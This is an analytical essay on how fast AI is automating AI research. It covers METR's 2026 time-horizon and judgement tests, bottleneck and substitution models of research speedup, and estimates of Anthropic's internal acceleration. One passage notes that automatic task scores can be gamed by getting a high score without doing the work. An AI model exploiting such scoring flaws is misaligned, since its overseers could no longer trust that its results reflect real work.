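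The correction to the balance between model size and training data fits this argument. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it cost little until training runs became huge, and that people found it soon after it began to matter. Finding it also required many expensive runs. The eventual gain was less than fourfold.

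Byrnes nevertheless expects a sudden advance if a new kind of AI replaces language models. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Byrnes infers that researchers quickly get close to the best version of a method, much as Christiano said of algorithms in general. If the new method also needed little computation and training data, as Byrnes expects, its effect would not be spread out by slow growth in both, as the transformer's was. Language models offer no example of such a method, since their largest known gain depended on large amounts of computation and data.

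## METR's 2026 tests: do research skills rise together?

People invented the transformer. AI systems now do part of the work that leads to such ideas, and if they suddenly got much better at it, every field that uses AI methods could benefit. Whether that can happen depends on which skills research requires and whether they improve together.

A machine-learning project involves at least six tasks: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running and debugging it, reading the results, and judging whether they matter. If all six depend on one ability, AI's research skill can jump as suddenly as its performance on a single problem. If they improve separately, research skill should behave more like an average, and a leap in one task will raise it only a little.

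An average isn't quite the right comparison, though, because strength in one part doesn't offset failure in another. Perfect code doesn't help if the experiment answers the wrong question. In the invented example below, a project succeeds only if all six parts go right, so its chance of success is the product of their probabilities. Choosing the question and judging what matters count as judgement, and the other four parts count as technical work.

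| Model | Each technical part | Each judgement part | Average of the six | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Better technical work | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Better judgement too | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Improving only the technical parts raises the average by 26 points, but the model still fails at more than nine projects in ten. If judgement then catches up, the average rises by another 20 points and the success rate by 69 points. As on the imaginary benchmark where 60 tasks all needed one shared skill, the success rate jumps when the last missing skill improves, whichever skill that is.

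The example is exaggerated, since researchers can notice a mistake and go back. A person can also supply the judgement that the model lacks. The model's coding is then useful right away, but projects move no faster than that person can choose and assess them.

### Long tasks with checkable answers

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published new tests of public models on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers a wide range of work relevant to AI research. Some tasks are long and have answers that a program can check. Others, which skilled people also attempted, involve coding or optimization (improving something measurable, such as a program's speed). The rest have answers that a program cannot grade.

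The time horizon on the mostly software-related tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks. On the coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the people METR tested.

The doubling time has always depended on which tasks and years one includes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, the test suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimates changed like this:

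| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, so only the other two rows compare the suites. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is well within the range of the earlier estimates for recent models, so it gives no sign of a break in 2026.

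Single releases don't stand out much either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That increase is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the rate since 2023, so Opus 4.6 was about two and a half months ahead of that rate. The 95% interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even at 66 hours it would be only about 13 months ahead.

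In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March this seemed much too conservative, but it turned out to be quite a good guess, as METR found at most 27 hours in November. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best horizon should have grown from Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours in February to about 68 by then. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of that estimate's interval, gives 30, which fits much better. Opus 4.6 may have been less capable than its estimate suggested, or an hour's worth of the new tasks may be harder than an hour's worth of the old ones.

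### Tasks that need judgement

In one of the harder-to-score tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers graded the designs. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

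According to the same article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both statements can be true if a design has to be well above the bar before anyone would use it. METR's grades are the better guide because they show a year of improvement that a verdict of "not useful" would hide.

Designing an evaluation requires much of what the coding tests leave out. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, find a task that needs it, and foresee how a model might score well without having it. An evaluation can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, so a working program is little evidence that the design is good. The grades depend on the taste of a few people at one organisation, which is a weakness. But those people design evaluations for a living, and a model that impressed them would be doing a real part of AI research.

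METR also had models score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than humans. The task leaves a model almost nothing to run or look up, so it has to judge how good the reasoning is. This is close to what a researcher does when judging whether a result matters, although someone can be bad at philosophy and still have good judgment about machine-learning experiments.

The same generation of models matches skilled people at coding, is around the bar at designing evaluations, and is still worse than people at judging arguments. These differences rule out the simplest version of the single-ability view, in which a model that is expert at one part of research is expert at every part.

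To interpret a jump in one skill, we need to know whether skills improve together. Models got better at both coding and evaluation design during the same year, so METR's tests don't show that the two improve separately. A single ability could drive both gains if evaluation design simply requires more of it than coding does. Or companies could have trained models on each kind of work separately, as in the "contingent" world that Epoch AI describes.

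Telling these apart would require comparing how fast each skill improves, but the grades have no unit, so going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" might be a small improvement or a very large one. This is an extreme case of Lewis's objection to benchmark scores. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Judgement and coding are both clearly improving, but nobody can say yet whether judgement is improving as fast as coding.

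### What a doubling means

For the software tasks there is a unit, but people have disputed whether it is a good one. METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α is the model's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If β stays the same from model to model, the horizon doubles each time ability rises by β. The exponential curve in METR's chart therefore reflects steady growth in ability, converted into hours.

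The conversion assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount every time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty depends on length from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of the older suite. They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. It therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

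A jump in the chart doesn't necessarily mean that ability grew faster. Suppose a model's ability grows steadily by one unit a year, while difficulty rises by half a unit from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks and by three units from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. The horizon would then grow tenfold in six months, but the next tenfold gain would take three years. Someone who saw only the horizons would report a burst of progress followed by stagnation.

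Models crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025. On the 228 tasks, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour. The flat stretch may explain some of the fast growth since 2023, but it can't explain the growth after early 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon more than five times as long. The horizon therefore doubled about every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

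Their statistical model gave each AI model a single ability score and each task a single difficulty, but these did not fully predict which models solved which tasks, so they added a term for the remaining mismatch. This is a small piece of evidence that, even within software, AI models have strengths and weaknesses that a single score doesn't capture. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon* uses METR's records of models at work to look for what the kinds of task they are better at have in common. It found little or no support for any of its hypotheses, which its author blames mostly on limits of the method and the data.

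### How good the human times are

A horizon in hours can only be as accurate as the human times it is based on. For the older suite, about four software engineers typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Measured times were scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for today's models. METR had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

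In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

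If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the slope of the trend doesn't change. An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. That range is wide, but at the current pace a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, their times would understate how long a typical engineer needs, especially for the longest tasks. The true horizons would then be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

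The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the timing. METR's switch from 170 to 228 tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, twice the largest change that ErnestScribbler found. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty. If changing the set of software tasks can have that much effect, we shouldn't expect research as a whole to have the same doubling time.

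### Tidy tasks and real ones

METR's older tasks are much tidier than most work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR checks each one for sixteen features that make real work messy. The average task has 3.2 of them, and none has more than eight. Unlike a researcher's ordinary work, the tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they need little outside context.

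AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own work. In mid-November OpenAI reported that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, METR-style estimates are 33 times what OpenAI finds internally and 41 times what Google finds. For the best models of 1 September, the METR-style estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

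Some of this gap comes from how Naam calculates it. The 26.7 hours are an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's own tests in November gave at most 27 hours at 50% success, a much easier standard.

Comparing the results requires converting between the two standards. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on, the way radioactive atoms decay. If so, a model that succeeds half the time at 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time at 27 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 8.7 hours, which is 43 times OpenAI's figure.

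Some tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. At the same failure rate, it could do this only on tasks of up to about 2.4 hours, which would shrink the gap to a factor of 12. If 20% or more were impossible, the model could not reach 80% at any task length, so it would have no 80% horizon.

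These calculations are rough. Reading a horizon as a steady failure rate requires something like the assumption that long tasks begin like shorter ones, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that nobody has established this. Still, a large gap probably remains after any reasonable correction. A factor of 12 is about 13 months of progress at METR's doubling time, which would be a short delay if horizons on real work grew equally fast. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is weak evidence because it covers only five months, but it suggests that progress on checkable tasks only partly carries over to messy work.

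### From mathematics to AI research

In an essay published on 13 November 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

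The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because full automation requires even the skills AI learns last, while Patel's first milestone requires only skill at AI research.

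Whether mathematics is a good guide depends on why AI got good at it so fast. If models became more intelligent, they should also get better at AI research, which presumably needs intelligence too. But the progress may instead come from reinforcement learning, which requires checkable answers. Mathematics and programming, where Epoch AI found progress speeding up, both have such answers, and so does cryptanalysis.

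Several leaps that look independent may thus share a cause, which is that their answers can be checked. In the averaging formula, gains in skills with checkable answers would be highly correlated because one training method improves them all, while other skills would be less affected. The parts of AI research differ a lot in how checkable their answers are. The times below are rough guesses.

| Part of research | What can check it | How soon |
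|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Test programs | Minutes |
| Running and debugging | Whether the run finishes and gives sensible numbers | Minutes to days |
| Designing experiments | A repeat run, though it can repeat the same mistake | Days to weeks |
| Reading results | Predictions about new data | Days to months |
| Choosing questions | Whether the answer turns out to be useful | Months to years |
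| Judging what matters | Later research, and people may still disagree | Years |

METR's results follow this order fairly well. Models are strongest at coding and optimization, around the bar at designing evaluations, and weakest at judging arguments. This supports the idea that checking matters, but there are only three kinds of task, and they also differ in other ways. METR's original suite can't test this idea because, as Ord noted, every task in it could be scored automatically.

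Patel's inference is strongest for improving training methods, a part of machine learning that resembles cryptanalysis. Any computer can calculate a language model's error at predicting text, so an AI could propose thousands of changes to a training method, try each on a small model, and keep those that lower the error. It wouldn't need good judgement about which changes to try, as long as the experiments take little compute. If a person's ideas work one time in ten and the AI's one time in a hundred, the AI finds as many by running ten times as many experiments. Lewis remarks that for something like scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative.

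But small experiments can rank ideas wrongly. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so an automatic search on small models would have rated it well but would not have shown that it was the most important idea of the decade. The search would also have revealed almost nothing about the right balance between model size and training data, where the gains also appear mainly at scale. Finding out what works at scale takes large training runs, and nobody can afford thousands of them.

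A proof doesn't have this problem, because it is either valid or invalid, and checking it usually takes far less work than finding it. METR's tests also have the limits of small experiments. RE-Bench, one source of its machine-learning tasks, gives participants eight hours per task. A model can beat skilled people at every task of that size and still be poor at predicting which results will hold when a company spends a thousand times as much on computing.

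Automatic scores in AI research are also easier to fool than a proof checker. When METR revised its suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53. When it removed a task or changed its definition, this was usually because the description was confusing, the scoring contained an error, or there was a way to get a high score without doing the work. People noticed these faults because they knew what each task was meant to measure. A system that trained itself on such scores would need the same kind of judgement to notice that it was getting better at the wrong thing.

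AI's success in mathematics is also weak evidence that it can choose good research questions, because people had already stated most of the famous problems it solved. Similarly, a year before the attack on HAWK, specialists had described the kind of symmetry to look for. AI researchers have to choose experiments without knowing in advance which ones will be worth doing.

On this evidence, Patel is probably right that the technical parts of AI research will follow mathematics, and METR's results suggest that much of this has already happened. Erdil's longer timeline is easier to defend for the remaining parts. But even if judgement improves slowly, overall progress could still be sudden. If judgement is what still holds projects back, a moderate improvement could make many of them succeed at once, and the software horizon would not predict this.

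Researchers could measure models' judgement directly, though slowly. They could mix experiments proposed by models with ones proposed by people, have experts rank them without knowing who proposed which, and then run them all to see which produced useful results. Repeating this with each new model would show whether judgement improves when coding does.

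## How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

When AI takes over half of a company's research work, the other half still takes people as long as before. That half soon limits how fast the research can go, however fast the AI gets. An AI's average skill across research tasks can therefore be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research.

### The slow part sets the pace

Suppose a research project used to take a year. AI now does a share s of the work k times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. The rest needs 1 − s years and the AI's share needs s/k years, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

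1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run with more processors. The factor stays below 1/(1 − s), however large k becomes.

| Share of the work that AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 81% | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

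If AI does its share of research work instantly, raising that share from 81% to 90% nearly doubles the speed of research, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten. An average over tasks would rise by nine points both times, so it wouldn't show the jump in speed that automating the last few tasks can produce. But this jump requires AI to be extremely fast at its share. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, going from 90% to 99% raises the overall speedup from 5.3 to 9.2 times.

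Judgement may well be among the last few tasks left to researchers, since models did worst at it in METR's 2026 tests. If choosing questions and weighing results take a tenth of a researcher's time and AI can't help with them, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

### When more of one thing can replace another

The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, but researchers can change the mix. Someone who can't tell which of ten ideas is best may try all ten if the code for each takes five minutes.

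Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) applies it to AI research by dividing the work into coding and everything else:

Y = [βC^ρ + (1 − β)R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, R is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. If AI makes coding g times as fast and researchers divide their time as well as possible, research speeds up by a factor of

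U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, this is the bottleneck formula again, with β as the share and g as the speed. When σ = 2, it is the ordinary weighted average βg + (1 − β). As σ approaches 1, it approaches g^β, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. So whether research behaves like an average depends on the size of σ.

If coding used to take half of researchers' time, the formula gives:

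| Coding becomes | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 50.5 |
| instant | 2 | 4 | no limit | no limit |

σ hardly matters while AI only doubles coding speed, so it is difficult to estimate from early experience. It matters a great deal later, because the research speed-up has a ceiling only if σ is below 1.

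Easy substitution also removes most of the late jump in research speed. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people. When that share grows from 90% to 99%, the speed-up rises from 9 times to 50 times under the strict formula. With σ = 1, it rises from 63 times to 95 times, because most of the benefit has already arrived. Research is faster throughout with easy substitution, and it speeds up more smoothly.

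### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked what this implies about the speed of its researchers, under three main assumptions: a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and researchers divide their time to produce the most research. To be cautious, Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with code.

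With σ = 1 the answer is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Surprisingly, it hardly changes for other values:

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researchers' overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

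If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend the time they save on coding on that other work. They will then produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all day coding, and a modest gain in coding speed is enough to explain the same output. These two effects on overall speed almost cancel when code output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which is close to the eightfold increase here.

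The figure also gives evidence about σ. In the strict bottleneck case, code is useful only in a fixed proportion to other work. Even if researchers stopped coding altogether, they could at most double their other work, so sensible researchers would at most double their code too, but they produced eight times as much. Kwa finds it unlikely that coding is more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17% of their time on it, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

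AI probably helps less with code where mistakes are costly. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa settles on roughly 2.5.

### What the extra code is worth

Most of the objections concern the first assumption. AI tends to write more lines of code than people do for the same function. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines, with a rough central value of 1.83. Dividing by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Kwa doubts that AI's wordiness explains much more than a factor of two, because output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, and the newer models did not seem much wordier.

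A second problem is code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a reworking of a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Such code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code.

In reply, one of Kwa's colleagues assumed that AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it has very little value. On those assumptions, there would be about 2.7 times as much useful code, and researchers would be only 1.6 times as fast.

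Commenters on the argument also questioned whether researchers divide their time well. Kwa infers from their choices that the extra code is useful, but someone sure that code can't replace thinking could equally infer that researchers write too much of it. One commenter suspected that most of the new code went into products such as Claude Code, which would make sense for the business but add nothing to research. The same commenter pointed out that code is easy to count, so staff have a reason to produce it whether or not it helps. Another, who builds software with AI agents, said the bottleneck was now good product ideas rather than coding.

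These objections are serious enough to make any figure between roughly 1.6 and 2.8 plausible for the second quarter. They do less to weaken the argument against a strict bottleneck, at least if the code was for research. Even 2.7 times as much useful code is slightly more than the doubling that a strict bottleneck allows, but a somewhat larger correction would remove that evidence too.

### Forty-five times the code

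Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 states that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The earlier figure of 8 times counted all contributors, not just engineers, and used 2021–2024 as its baseline, so the increase from 8 to 45 within a quarter may be partly due to the change in counting.

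Writing 45 times as much code doesn't make research progress 45 times faster, because coding is only part of the work, many of the extra lines do little, and a finished program may still have to wait for computing power before anyone learns whether the idea behind it works.

For a 45-fold increase in output, Kwa's formula gives a research speedup of √45, or 6.7 times, if σ = 1. The estimate depends little on σ when the increase in output is near 7.4-fold, but at 45-fold it ranges from 3.7 times with σ = 0.5 to 12 times with σ = 2. The lower estimate would also require coding to be about 550 times as fast per hour, which is hard to believe, so either σ is higher than 0.5 or a good deal of the new code is padding. The 45-fold figure is therefore less informative about research speed than the earlier, smaller one.

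The 90% is a share of code, so it can't be used as s in the bottleneck formula, which is a share of working time. If coding took half of researchers' time, AI did 90% of it instantly, and nobody had to check the result, s would be 45%. Under a strict bottleneck, research would then go about 1.8 times as fast.

A share of all research work would be closer to what the formula needs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, including how much research and development AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

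If AI did 26% of the old workload instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed, people would also have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast, which seems quite possible with AI assistance. But the 26% is a share of today's work, and it may overstate how much of the old workload AI does. When a kind of work becomes easier, people do more of it, so its share of all work grows even if nothing else gets done sooner.

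### Eleven weeks inside the company

All of these figures describe inputs to research, but METR tried to measure the output in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time workers, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The data included test scores of unreleased models, but METR neither asked nor got the chance to try those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

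Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to a conclusion, but not what had been redacted. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, though other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

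Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In April it described the effect of AI as well short of a doubling and "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

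Staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing. In METR's trial from early 2025, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

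METR measured one such effect directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The study compares two models on one task whose result can be checked by timing the script, so it can't confirm or refute a figure of 12 for research as a whole.

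### One bend, read several ways

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's complaint about unequal units applies here too, and it directly affects the main result.

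Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these models also rule out a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace, which public models alone could suggest.

There may still have been both a jump and a steeper slope afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they also fit a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. As with the first reasoning models, how much of the gain counts as a jump depends on which curve is fitted.

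METR also ran the analysis on models from all developers and got only 1.4. Perhaps the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or perhaps Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors, in which case the industry-wide figure is the misleading one.

One objection, on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, is that AI assistance may have contributed little to Anthropic's faster progress. The industry's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but mainly because of OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has had a single doubling, so Anthropic's may be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year late.

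This is a strong objection to the public part of the case, because a bend in a curve looks the same whatever caused it. METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, and its reasons for thinking AI has since become the main cause are redacted. Future data may help. A one-time improvement in training should leave progress at its new, steady rate, while AI that keeps speeding up its own development might make the curve steeper still. But this test is imperfect, because good ideas get harder to find, and AI may have to help more and more just to keep the rate steady.

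### From company speed back to researcher speed

If progress really has doubled, how much faster must researchers be working? Kwa uses a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed of research and development = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Under this rule, if researchers work 2.8 times as fast with the same computing power, research and development moves about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research and development.

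Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a much higher number. For capabilities to grow twice as fast, labour must speed up four to nine times. Capabilities grow through better methods and larger training runs. If each used to contribute half of the growth and only methods speed up, methods must advance three times as fast for total growth to double. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Methods need both labour and experiments, which Cotra counts as equally important, so labour must speed up by the square of that range.

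Cotra raises the estimate to account for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at a factor of about ten. This is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. The result is fairly close to the factor of 12 that staff reported, though both numbers are very uncertain.

Whether researchers need to be ten times as fast depends on how much their computing power changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have K times as many testable ideas will want K times as much computing power to test them. If both grow by K, labour contributes a factor of K^0.55 and experiments a factor of K^0.45, so research speeds up by a factor of K. Researchers would then need to be only 2.5 to 3 times as fast for methods to advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast,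 which is close to Kwa's estimate from the eightfold increase in code.

Tadepalli's calculation also attributes the acceleration differently. If METR's 80% is split 55 to 45 between labour and computing power, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and extra computing power for experiments for 36%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a separate budget.

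The argument assumes that extra computing power costs the same however much a company buys. If each additional chip is harder to get, Anthropic would have bought fewer, and AI accounts for more of the speedup. Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling before AI's share reached 80%. Tadepalli also acknowledges that METR may have counted the extra computing power as an effect of AI, because it became worth buying only once AI could supply the experiments. In that case, the two accounts largely agree about the past but still differ about the future, because a better model, unlike a data centre, can be copied to every researcher in a day.

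### Can a shortage of computing power keep progress smooth?

Even if AI's research skill does jump, perhaps because judgement catches up with coding, experiments would still need chips. Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing steadily, at about fourfold a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

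Under Greenblatt's rule, a tenfold increase in labour at fixed computing power speeds up research 3.5-fold. The rule assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power is 1. If σ is 0.5 and the weights stay the same, the tenfold increase only doubles the speed of research, and even unlimited labour raises it no more than 2.2-fold. Tadepalli recounts that one Anthropic researcher told METR they were no longer held back by code, only by ideas and computing power. Even an AI with excellent ideas would need some large training runs, because small experiments can rank ideas wrongly.

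Davidson (2026), however, points out in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's labour has already sped up a lot without much sign of a limit. Some economists had expected progress to stay at the pace of the slower input, and a doubling rules out the strongest versions of that view. In the numbers above, σ = 0.5 implies a ceiling of 2.2, which methods have already passed if they really are advancing 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The conclusion is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because then computing power for experiments also grew. Davidson still finds it plausible that the limit will take effect later.

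METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this. A company can shift computing power from serving customers to experiments much faster than it can build data centres. This would temporarily ease the limit on computing power for experiments, but it would reduce revenue and work only once.

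A shortage of chips would probably do a lot to smooth out a leap in coding, but much less for a leap in choosing what to test. Faster coding produces more experiments that compete for the same chips, whereas better judgement makes each experiment more likely to be worth running. If one in ten experiments used to be worth running and an improved model raises that to one in two, the same chips yield five times as many useful results. The rule for labour and computing power doesn't capture this difference because it treats labour as a single quantity.

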